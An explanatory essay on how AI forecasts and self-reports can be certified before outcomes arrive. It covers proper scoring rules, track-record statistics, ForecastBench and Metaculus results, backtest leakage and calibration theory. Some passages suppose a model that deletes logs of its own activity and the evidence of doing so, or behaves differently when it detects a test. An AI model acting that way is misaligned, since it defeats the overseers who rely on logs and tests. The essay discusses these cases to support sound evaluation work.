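# Certifying AI forecasts and self-reports before their outcomes are known

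## What would it mean to certify a forecast before its outcome is known?

A probabilistic forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely the forecaster thinks an event is. Weather services have long published such forecasts for rain, and people now also ask large language models (AI systems that learn from large bodies of text) for forecasts about elections, prices and the course of technology. People usually judge a forecaster by waiting for the outcomes and comparing them with the forecasts. But some people have to act before the outcome is known, and some claims have outcomes that nobody will ever see. Certifying a forecast in advance would mean establishing, without using the outcome, how far one can rely on it.

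Suppose a ministry asks a model how likely it is that advances in AI will have caused major dislocations in white-collar employment by 2040, and the model answers 3%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) uses this scenario as an example of a question with slow feedback. Suppose also that a company, before giving a model access to its servers, asks whether the model would ever delete logs of its own activity to finish a task, and the model answers that it would not. This second answer is a self-report, which is a model's statement about its own chance of success, behaviour, past actions or internal state. The ministry and the company each have to decide now how much weight to give the answer they received.

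### Why the outcome is missing

The ministry has no outcome yet because 2040 is fourteen years away. It will eventually have one if the question is worded precisely enough, but "major dislocations" has no agreed threshold. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a forum post, says a track record is meaningful only if people agree afterwards whether the event happened. Karger and colleagues propose using early-warning signs to shorten the wait. For the 2040 scenario, experts in 2015 nominated three signs, chosen to correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with one another. These signs can be checked sooner, but their correlation with the 2040 outcome is a judgment that nobody can check before then.

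The company faces a different difficulty because its question is conditional. If the model never meets a situation in which deleting logs would help, there will be no outcome to observe. Counterfactual forecasts all have this problem. For example, no statistics office will ever publish the employment figures of a world in which AI research stopped in 2026. Reports about some internal states have it too. When a model reports that a certain line in its instructions did not influence its answer, the network's computation may well determine whether the report is true, but no later event will reveal it. The company can observe outcomes for part of its question by staging the situation, with a copy of the server and a reason to delete the logs, but it still needs an argument that the model would behave the same way on the real server.

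Sometimes the outcome already exists, but nobody has checked it. For example, a coding agent may report that all tests passed before anyone has read the log of the run. Nobody can score the claim without an outcome record, which is a checked record of what happened. Forecasters' claims about their own success have the same problem. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, starts from the premise that nobody can trust, license or sell an agent whose track record outsiders cannot verify.

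Verifying test records takes labour, and unverified records can replace some of it as long as someone checks a sample of them and accepts a much longer test. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) derives upper bounds on failure from test sessions, and examines the effect of having a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, label the sessions as successes or failures. Luna's labels were right 81.56% of the time. At a stopping threshold of 0.1, testing with perfect labels required 3,045 sessions. A method that used Luna's labels and audited a random tenth of the sessions needed about 70% fewer checked labels, but required 8,943 sessions. Another method, which also sent the most uncertain sessions for checking, required 6,291.

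### One claim and one outcome

A certifier also has to say what the certificate covers. It could cover a single claim, such as the 3%, or a forecaster within a stated domain, such as this model on questions about labour markets. It could also cover the process that produces the claims, which consists of the model, its training, instructions and search tools, and any averaging of several answers.

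Even for a single claim, it is unclear what would make it correct. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) illustrates two possible standards with a die. If the question is whether a roll will give a six, the forecast can be judged against the result, 1 or 0, or against the probability of a six, 1/6. The probability is the better standard, since a forecaster who said 1/6 made no mistake when the six came up. However, outside dice and similar cases, the probability is usually unknowable.

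*On Individual Risk* (2014) argues that frequencies in a group of similar cases severely constrain the probabilities one can assign to individual cases, but do not define them. If a hundred scenarios each have a forecast of 3% and three come true, the result fits the forecasts. But it would fit equally well if ten of the scenarios had a 30% chance and the other ninety had none.

A single outcome can discredit a probability strictly between 0 and 1 but cannot refute it, because the forecast allowed for both results. Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, measures the discredit with a bet. A sceptic bets one unit on the event at the forecaster's odds, and the factor by which the stake grows measures the evidence against the forecast. If the forecast was 3% and the event happens, the sceptic collects 1/0.03, or about 33 units. That result is embarrassing,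 but a forecaster who is right to say 3% on a hundred questions should expect about three like it. The sceptic must place the bet beforehand, because some improbable event or other always happens and could be picked out afterwards.

If 2040 passes without the event, the ministry's figure will remain nearly as untested as it is today. A sceptic who bet one unit against the event at the ministry's odds would collect only 1/0.97, or 1.03 units. The outcome would favour the 3% forecast only slightly over a rival's 10% forecast, by a ratio of 0.97 to 0.90. Only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% can be proved wrong by a single outcome.

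*Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) repeats the statistician Philip Dawid's point that nothing can be asserted about the accuracy of a weather forecast on any particular day. It then examines 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts that one Chicago forecaster made between 1972 and 1976, and concludes that the forecaster was undoubtedly doing a good job. A record that long supports a judgment about the forecaster that no single day could.

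### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

The Chicago forecaster was well calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the things called 70% likely happen. Discrimination is how much a forecaster's probabilities differ between events that happen and events that do not. Statisticians call calibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution". Zhu and Ebert, writing for weather forecasters, treat the two as independent attributes, and their independence matters a good deal to how useful a certificate is.

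Measuring either one requires a scoring formula that forecasters cannot exploit by misstating their beliefs. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A forecaster who believes there is a 40% chance of rain would then minimise the expected penalty by stating 0%. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster who believes distribution Q cannot expect a lower penalty by stating any other distribution P. The rule is strictly proper if only stating Q minimises the expected penalty.

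The best-known strictly proper rule is the one that the meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised at the US Weather Bureau. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. To see that the score is proper, let the forecaster believe q and state p. The expected penalty is

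q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest when p equals q. The same formula shows how weak the incentive becomes for rare events. A forecaster who believes 3% and states 0% adds only 0.03², or 0.0009, to the expected penalty.

Brier's article includes ten forecasts of rain for a period in which it rained three times. Suppose a forecaster who couldn't tell which occasions were more likely to be rainy had said 30% every time. This forecaster would be perfectly calibrated, since it rained on 30% of the occasions. The squared error would be 0.7² = 0.49 for each of the three rainy occasions and 0.3² = 0.09 for each of the seven dry ones, for a mean of 0.21. (Brier summed over both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the figure to 0.42.) No other constant forecast would have scored better, but it wouldn't help anyone choose a dry day.

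Allan Murphy's decomposition of 1973 shows where the 0.21 comes from. In the form that Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives, group the N forecasts by stated value. Let the forecaster state the value pₖ on nₖ occasions, let fₖ be the frequency of the event on those occasions, and let f be its frequency overall, the base rate. Then

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − pₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f).

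The first sum is the calibration error. The second is discrimination, which lowers the score. The last term is base-rate uncertainty, which depends only on the questions and, as Zhu and Ebert point out, not on forecast quality. The table applies the formula to the constant forecaster and to two invented competitors who can pick out five days on which all the rain fell.

| Forecasts over the ten days | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
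|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 60% on the five days, 0% on the rest | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 90% on the five days, 10% on the rest | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The forecaster who says 90% and 10% overstates both probabilities, but a user with the record can correct this by reading 90% as 60% and 10% as 0%, which lowers the score to 0.12. This method cannot fix the constant forecaster, because correcting the numbers does not create discrimination. A certificate of calibration alone is therefore weak. A model that answered 3% to every scenario about 2040 might qualify for one, and the ministry would still not know which scenario to prepare for.

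Language models' Brier scores can be broken down in the same way. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search tools and no context beyond the question. On questions that settled after the training data ended, Claude Opus had a calibration error of 0.012, discrimination of 0.034 and base-rate uncertainty of 0.215, for a Brier score of 0.193. Always stating the base rate would have scored 0.215, so the model's knowledge of individual questions improved its score only slightly under these conditions. On older questions, which its training data could have covered, Opus discriminated better (0.048) but scored worse (0.207), because its calibration was poorer and a more even split between yes and no raised the uncertainty term to 0.233. Raw Brier scores from different sets of questions are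 not comparable without this breakdown.

The decomposition has limits. When a forecaster rarely repeats a number, analysts have to sort the forecasts into bins, and Siegert notes that the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the score. The base rate can also be too easy to beat when the events follow a trend or seasonal pattern that any simple forecast would capture. Finally, Waghmare and Ziegel observe that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

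### Evidence and certificates

All these scores need outcomes. *Prequential probability* (2009) states Dawid's prequential principle, which says that a test of a forecaster should use only the forecasts and the outcomes, and ignore the strategy behind the forecasts. That rule is sensible when outcomes are plentiful, since a forecaster with an excellent record is excellent even if its method is strange. When the questions that matter have no known outcomes, the rule leaves the certifier with nothing to test. The certifier can then turn to process-level evidence, which is evidence about the inputs, reasoning, internal computation and training that produced a claim.

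Evidence raises confidence in a forecaster when reliable forecasters are more likely to produce it than unreliable ones. If 90% of reliable forecasters and 60% of unreliable ones would pass a check, a pass turns even odds that a forecaster is reliable into odds of 3 to 2. A pass is useful, but the ministry still can't tell from it how wrong the 3% could be.

A certificate states a bound on error, the scope within which the bound holds, and the assumptions behind it. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) uses a small calibration set to compute a guaranteed lower limit on how often a question-answering system's top-ranked answer is acceptable. With 500 calibration questions, the gap between the certified level and the coverage in testing is at most about 0.002. The experiments support this only for single questions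 with single answers. As with conformal methods generally, the guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions as if both came from one shuffled pile. It holds on average over such questions and gives no figure for any particular one.

A similar certificate for the ministry would require many settled questions that language models had answered fourteen years ahead, and no language model is old enough to have any. One could certify the model's accuracy at ninety days and assume that it carries over to 2040, but the certificate would then depend almost entirely on that assumption. The company is somewhat better placed. It can use staged sessions to bound the rate at which the model deletes logs, assuming that the model does not behave differently when it detects a test.

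Short of a certificate, several kinds of evidence are available before the outcome:

- A track record consists of the forecaster's scores on settled questions that it answered before they were settled, and its weight depends on how many there are and how closely they resemble the new question.
- A backtest scores the forecaster on past events while confining it to information from before they happened.
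- Coherence is agreement of a set of stated probabilities with the laws of probability, and *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures departures from it by arbitrage profit, the gain a bettor could guarantee against them.
- Revisions offer a test through the martingale property, the requirement that a belief's next change be zero on average given the present belief, so that for a forecast of 3% a small chance of a large rise offsets a large chance of a small fall.
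- Other forecasters provide a comparison, and peer prediction scores a report by its statistical relation to their reports instead of by the outcome.
- Written reasoning can expose a wrong fact or a missing step behind a probability.
- A model's earlier predictions of its own success and behaviour can be set against what it went on to do.
- Measurements inside the network bear on grounding, the property of a self-report that it is caused by the state or behaviour it describes.

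Many of these yield a proxy measure, a quantity available before the outcome and used as a sign of accuracy. Karger and colleagues, who themselves propose scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments, advise caution about such measures. They would credit a proxy only if it has been shown to reduce noise or bias in the estimates, or to predict objective indicators of the truth.

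## How much does a track record prove?

Proxy measures are usually checked against scores on settled questions, so the value of most proxies depends on how much those scores prove. A forecaster can pass some calibration tests by strategy alone. But to beat the base rate's Brier score by a wide margin on many varied questions whose answers nobody could look up, a forecaster needs knowledge of the individual questions or access to someone else's.

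### How many settled questions are enough?

Suppose a model has called 100 things 90% likely, and 90 of them happened. If the outcomes are independent, the observed frequency has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, either way, so the record fits true frequencies from roughly 84% to 96%. Someone who loses the same amount of money each time an event fails to happen would expect to lose four times as much at 84% as at 96%.

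The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Four hundred forecasts at 90% would leave a margin of 3 points, and a margin of 1 point would require about 3,500.

The company that worries about deleted logs is looking for a rare event, and it may never see one in testing. Suppose the model goes through 300 staged sessions and deletes nothing. If its true rate of deletion were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 1%. After n sessions with no deletions, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. One deletion in the 300 sessions would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Even a test with no deletions should not reassure the company much if it plans 10,000 sessions a month, since a 1% rate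 would mean about a hundred deletions a month.

Both calculations assume that cases are independent, which is rarely true of forecasting questions. Suppose the 100 forecasts cover ten elections, with ten questions about each. If outcomes within an election have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the observed frequency is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what it would be if they were independent. The 100 forecasts then carry as much information as about 27 independent ones, and the margin grows from 6 points to 11. The effect can be larger in staged tests. If the 300 sessions are thirty rewordings of each of ten scenarios, and the model always does the same thing within a scenario, the company has ten cases instead of 300, and the upper bound is 26%.

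*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) points out that when many questions in a benchmark depend on one event, a forecaster can answer them all as if one outcome were certain. This gives it a good chance of ranking first, despite a poor expected score.

Looking only at winners creates a related problem. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) mentions a developer at the forecasting company Preseen who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. When all bettors are ranked by return, lucky ones appear near the top along with skilled ones. The $1.94 million is therefore much weaker evidence of skill for an account picked from the top of a list of many thousands than it would be for one chosen in advance.

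### Where AI forecasters stood in late 2026

Researchers usually compare AI forecasters with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this with questions about events that have not yet happened. Half of the questions in each round are dataset questions, which software generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

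In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, runs several models on news retrieved for each question, then uses another model to review their reasoning. A test comparing its accuracy with the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, so a difference of the observed size would not be unusual if the two were equally accurate. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind ranged from 0.14 to 0.16. However, a high p-value means only that the test did not find a difference, which is likely with noisy data even if a difference exists. On dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

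There is little human data for this comparison. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that it comes from 39 superforecasters who made their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions have settled. The latest models have answered none of the same questions, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market had 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. Cassi's adjusted score, on different questions, was −0.0220. The 95% interval around each figure is more than 0.03 wide, too wide to show which did better.

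Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas in earlier trials teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer. The objection is still fair, because the benchmark tested people under conditions that nobody paying for their forecasts would choose. The institute announced a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

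A more serious difficulty is that a forecaster can score well on the market questions by copying the market. Forecasters on ForecastBench, human and AI, see the market price from ten days before the due date. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted that price unchanged would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where always saying 50% earns 50 points and higher is better. The superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi 76.6 in August 2026, but three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than the copier. A stricter test compared entries with the price on the due date, which the questions did not show. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests.

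The institute's baseline models answered the same questions with and without the market price. They typically scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than forecasting 50% every time. Models with better search tools would presumably lose less. But a record earned with access to market prices proves little about questions that have no market, such as the ministry's question about employment in 2040.

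Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares bots with more recent human forecasts. Each season, a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions as the bots, which cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten bots on the opposing team based on their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions can't get a bot selected. The team scores below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

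| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The improvement between 2025 and 2026 is too large to put down to chance, but the spring results don't settle whether the bots or the professionals are now ahead. Metaculus gives the spring score, over 99 questions, a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which includes zero. If the scores kept the same spread, it would take about 830 questions, or more than eight such seasons, for the interval around an edge of 1.25 points to exclude zero. The professionals had the better score on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won by larger margins. The bots did better on numeric questions (3.47) than on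 yes-or-no questions (−2.51), though Metaculus advises against reading much into this because only 21 questions were numeric.

Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Adding more bots to a team doesn't close the gap. The median of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Bots also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, the Hindustan Times reported, on questions such as the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. One man in Texas built the winning bot in less than 150 hours. The questions all settled within about four months, and the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a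 forecaster who works with Preseen, compares recent results like this to exhibition matches. The Cup shows that a good bot can beat a strong open field, but the comparison with professionals is better evidence about parity.

### Backtests and leakage

Live tests are slow, and a developer who changes a bot has to start the test again. Backtests use questions that have already been settled, so they could cover thousands in an afternoon. Most people would remember the result of last year's election, but a language model's training data doesn't include the result if it ended before the election. If the model's search tool also returns only pages from before the election, its answer should be a real forecast.

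Information about the outcome can still reach the model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes parametric leakage, where the outcome is in the training data, from feature leakage, where it is in the inputs. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not reliably prevent parametric leakage, and date filters on search engines can miss feature leakage because a page with an old date may contain a later update.

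Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, set out a protocol against both. Each question has a settlement date and a prediction date, which is the last day from which the model may see information. The protocol admits a question for a given model only if

training cutoff ≤ prediction date < settlement date.

The model proposes search queries, but the evaluation software attaches the date limit, so the model cannot remove it. A second model then reads each search result and removes those that contain later information. This second model never sees the question or the possible answers, so it cannot pass on hints through its choice of what to remove. Ma and colleagues ran 27 model configurations three times each on 300 questions. An audit found that 1.37% of the retrieved material still leaked later information.

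That small chance of a leak grows with each search result a model uses, and a model in this test may make four searches with five results each. If leaks were spread evenly over the results, a model that used all twenty would see at least one in about 24% of its attempts. Many leaked pages won't contain the answer, so the share of spoiled attempts is probably smaller. Ma and colleagues also set the prediction date one day before settlement, so a high score in their test would be poor evidence of how well a model forecasts a question that settles in a year.

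The training cutoff is itself uncertain and easy to misapply. Ma and colleagues call the published date an operational proxy, since a model's knowledge can end at different times for different subjects. Li and colleagues, whose Brier scores for Claude models appeared earlier, labelled questions "post-cutoff" if they settled on or after 30 June 2025. But their own list puts the training cutoffs of three of the four Claude models later, in July 2025, August 2025 and January 2026. Some outcomes in the "post-cutoff" group may therefore have been in the training data. The scores in that group were modest, so leakage cannot have helped much, but the group does not separate forecasting from recall as intended.

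Small amounts of leakage matter because claims about AI forecasting skill rest on small differences in score. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, reports that a system called AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108 in a backtest on two ForecastBench rounds, against 0.111 for the superforecaster median. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. They also ran a live test against market prices, but it covered only 64 markets, too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

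An earlier claim fared worse. In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, presented FiveThirtyNine, a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as a superhuman forecaster. In a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, the bot picked the right side 87.7% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd, a difference of about one question. Critics soon found that the bot's search could return articles from after the supposed forecast date. When Danny Halawi, who had built his own forecasting system, ran the bot on newer questions, it did clearly worse than the crowd.

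Even with every leaked page removed, the questions themselves can give away what happened. One question in the 2026 Metaculus Cup asked whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who were not passengers on the ship MV Hondius. This was fair in the Cup because the outbreak was already news. In a backtest dated a year earlier, the same question would reveal that there will be an outbreak on that ship. Questions written from later news articles will often leak information this way, since the articles exist only because something happened. Paleka and co-authors describe a case in which logic alone gives the answer. If a question asks whether something will happen by 2040 and it has already settled in 2026, the answer must be yes, because a no could not settle until 2040. A model that used this pattern could answer such questions perfectly without any knowledge of the subject.

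Backtests also become less reliable as developers reuse the same questions. According to the Hindustan Times, a bot's owners can wipe its memory and rerun it on the same past questions as often as they like, an advantage that no human forecaster has. This helps with development, but if a developer tries 100 equally good versions whose errors are independent, the best will score about 2.5 standard errors above its true level by luck alone. Versions of one bot share many errors, so the exaggeration is smaller. Measuring how much of the gain is real requires questions that the developer has never used.

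### Errors in the outcome record

A score is also reliable only if the recorded outcomes are right. Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated at 90%, but 5% of outcomes are recorded with yes and no swapped. The recorded frequency will be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%, so the forecaster will look overconfident by 4 points. Adding more questions will not correct this error.

Errors in the recorded outcomes hurt confident forecasters' scores most. Someone who gives 99% to events that all happen should have a Brier score of 0.0001. If 2% of the recorded outcomes are wrong, the score becomes 0.0197, and that increase is larger than the superforecasters' advantage over the market on ForecastBench. A rival who says 90% on the same questions would lose less from each error, so a few mistaken entries could change the order of two good forecasters.

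When failures are rare, the worst errors reviewers can make are missed failures. If the company's reviewers catch 80% of log deletions, finding none in 300 sessions bounds the true rate at 1.25%, compared with 1% if they caught every deletion. This correction assumes that reviewers miss deletions at random. But a model that deletes logs may also delete the evidence that it did so, and a review that relied on those logs would find nothing, however many sessions it covered.

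People cannot settle thousands of questions by hand, so benchmarks increasingly use software. For a question about a dataset, the software looks up the answer, and the main risks are a revised statistic or a changed definition. For a question about a news event, a language model has to search for what happened and decide whether it meets the question's wording. GPT-5.6 Luna, which labelled test sessions in a study described earlier, was right only about four times in five, though reading session logs is a different job from settling news questions. The settling model may also make the same errors as the forecaster. If both rely on the same mistaken article, the forecaster's mistake counts as a success. Having people independently settle a sample of the questions would expose this, provided the sample included questions on which the forecaster appeared to do well.

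Financial stakes don't guarantee a reliable track record either. Li and colleagues treat Polymarket's outcomes as reliable because financial settlement forces precise criteria. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) criticizes prediction markets for repeatedly frustrating their users by gaming those criteria. Both can be right, because precise wording makes an outcome easy to determine, but that outcome may not be the one readers of the question had in mind.

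A published scoreboard can mislead even when its outcomes are correct. In March 2026, ForecastBench's leaderboard file switched from raw Brier scores, where lower is better, to an index where higher is better, but kept the same column names. Dominus also found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April, the figure given in Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The index fell because it depends on the pool of questions, which had become harder. The adjusted score was −0.0173 on both dates, so it is safer to quote.

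### New versions, other subjects and longer horizons

A track record describes how a particular system performed in the past, and the system often changes before anyone uses the record. Cassi's entry on ForecastBench has the same general design as in January 2026, but the company has since changed how it gathers, organises and synthesises information. Although the change may well be an improvement, the January scores only measure the earlier version.

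Newer models do not reliably forecast better. Li and colleagues compared successive Claude versions on the same questions, without search. Sonnet 4.6 was not significantly different from Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.6 was slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1, by 0.009 Brier points. On 34 geopolitical questions, Opus's Brier score worsened from 0.102 to 0.229. That drop may be partly chance, because the sample is small and this was the largest change among nine subjects. But a buyer who had chosen Opus for its geopolitical record could not have seen the drop in the overall score. Metaculus ran many models with the same prompt and news source, and GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 while its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 8.6, with overlapping intervals. The season table shows clear progress over several years, but progress from one version to the next is too irregular for a certificate to carry over without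 a new test.

Changes of subject seem to matter more than changes of model version. For each model Li and colleagues tested, the gap between its best and worst subjects was several times the largest gap between any two Claude versions on the whole set. The best subject also varied by model. Part of the gap between subjects reflects their different base rates.

A good record on ordinary questions gives the company limited support, because the company needs a conditional forecast, which estimates how likely one thing is if another happens. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year before Astral Codex Ten wrote about them in November 2026. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems still fell short of top superforecasters.

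The ministry needs a record that extends over years. AI systems already answer questions about events that far away. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes asking a bot from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds will halve by 2040, and getting a probability of 7% five minutes later. The bot gave specific and sensible reasons, but nobody can yet compare such an answer with an outcome. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment is still better for forecasts spanning years, though nobody has been able to test this rigorously.

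Evidence from human forecasters suggests that skill declines as people predict further ahead, and faster for some than for others. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell apart events that would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. That is a large advantage, but it was measured over less than a year. For longer periods, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people had made in 2022 on 38 questions that settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, though with only 38 questions the study could have missed a moderate advantage for either group.

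*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski, Satopää and Chen, 2023) reports the longest test, which scored judgments made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the subjects where expertise had not helped at short range. The ministry therefore has little reason to trust a model's forecasts for 2040 if the model cannot beat a simple base rate on labour-market questions ninety days ahead. Beating the base rate counts in the model's favour, but the study covered only human forecasters and two slow-moving subjects, and it does not show how much to discount a language model's accuracy over fourteen years.

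Waiting for the outcomes would help less than one might expect. If the ministry put a hundred questions to the model today and scored them all in 2040, many of the answers would depend on the same recessions, elections and technical advances. The hundred outcomes could therefore provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones. The model would also be fourteen years out of date by the time it had a record.

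## Can an ignorant forecaster pass any test?

Since the ministry can't wait until 2040, a test that needs no outcomes would suit it. Suppose the ministry has a hundred yes-or-no questions and two models to choose from. One model gives every question a 90% chance of yes, and the other gives 10%. Both are coherent, because each model's probabilities for yes and no add up to 100%, and each can treat the questions as independent, so that the chance of two yeses is 81% for one model and 1% for the other. No bettor could guarantee a profit against either. But they cannot both be calibrated, because whatever share of the questions turns out to be yes, at least one model will be wrong by 40 points or more.

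Both models pass a coherence test, so passing cannot by itself rule out an error of 40 points. Adding more questions with more logical connections between them would not help, because a forecaster can be nearly certain of any possible future and still be coherent. Passing is evidence of accuracy only if we also assume something that links coherence to the world, for instance that the more coherent of two similarly trained models is usually the more accurate. That may be true of language models, but checking requires questions whose outcomes are known. Agreement between forecasters also needs such an assumption to count as evidence of accuracy, since a hundred copies of the 90% model would agree perfectly whether or not they were accurate.

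### Calibration without knowledge

Outcomes would expose at least one of the two models, but they help less against a forecaster who knows the test and prepares for it.

Suppose a forecaster announces the chance of rain each evening, having seen all the weather so far. In 1982 Philip Dawid proved that the forecasts will eventually be calibrated if the forecaster announces the true probabilities. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a proof that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also become calibrated, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) contrasts the two results. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper because the result "cannot be true", and it took seven years to appear.

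The randomness is essential. An opponent who controls the weather and can predict every forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be at least 50 points away from the frequency of rain on the days when the forecaster gave it. The opponent can't do this if the forecaster picks each forecast at random and the opponent has to choose the weather without seeing it.

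Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and this opponent, whom he calls the rainmaker. The game lasts T days, and the forecaster may use only N evenly spaced values. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, including any odds the rainmaker uses. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest permitted value. Rounding adds an error of at most 1/(2N). Luck adds an expected error of at most ½√(N/T), because the T days are spread over N values. If T is N³, the bound on the error from luck is also 1/(2N), so the expected calibration error is at most 1/N.

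The forecaster then does not need to know the rainmaker's strategy, because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. In a game with finitely many strategies, if a player has a good enough reply to each strategy the opponent might use, including random ones, then the player also has a single random strategy that does as well against all of them. This does not follow from logic alone. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but nobody is the mother of all children. It holds here because the players can randomise. The forecaster therefore has one strategy with an expected calibration error of at most 1/N, whatever the weather. A thousand days are enough for an error of 10 percentage points, and 8,000 for an error of 5.

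The proof doesn't construct the strategy, but simple procedures exist. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) surveys a family of algorithms that make forecasts by correcting past mistakes and need no information about the future. Their forecasts may not be very useful, since *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) objects that such methods often just end up predicting base rates.

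*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) concludes that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration, since it also rewards discrimination. The paper then shows how to improve someone else's rain forecasts as they arrive, by replacing each one with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the original forecaster's calibration error, whatever the weather does. The replacement forecasts may still be miscalibrated, but a second procedure, which chooses forecasts partly at random, guarantees both calibration and the lower score. A developer can therefore use the second procedure to calibrate a model's forecasts without knowing anything about their subject, as long as outcomes keep arriving.

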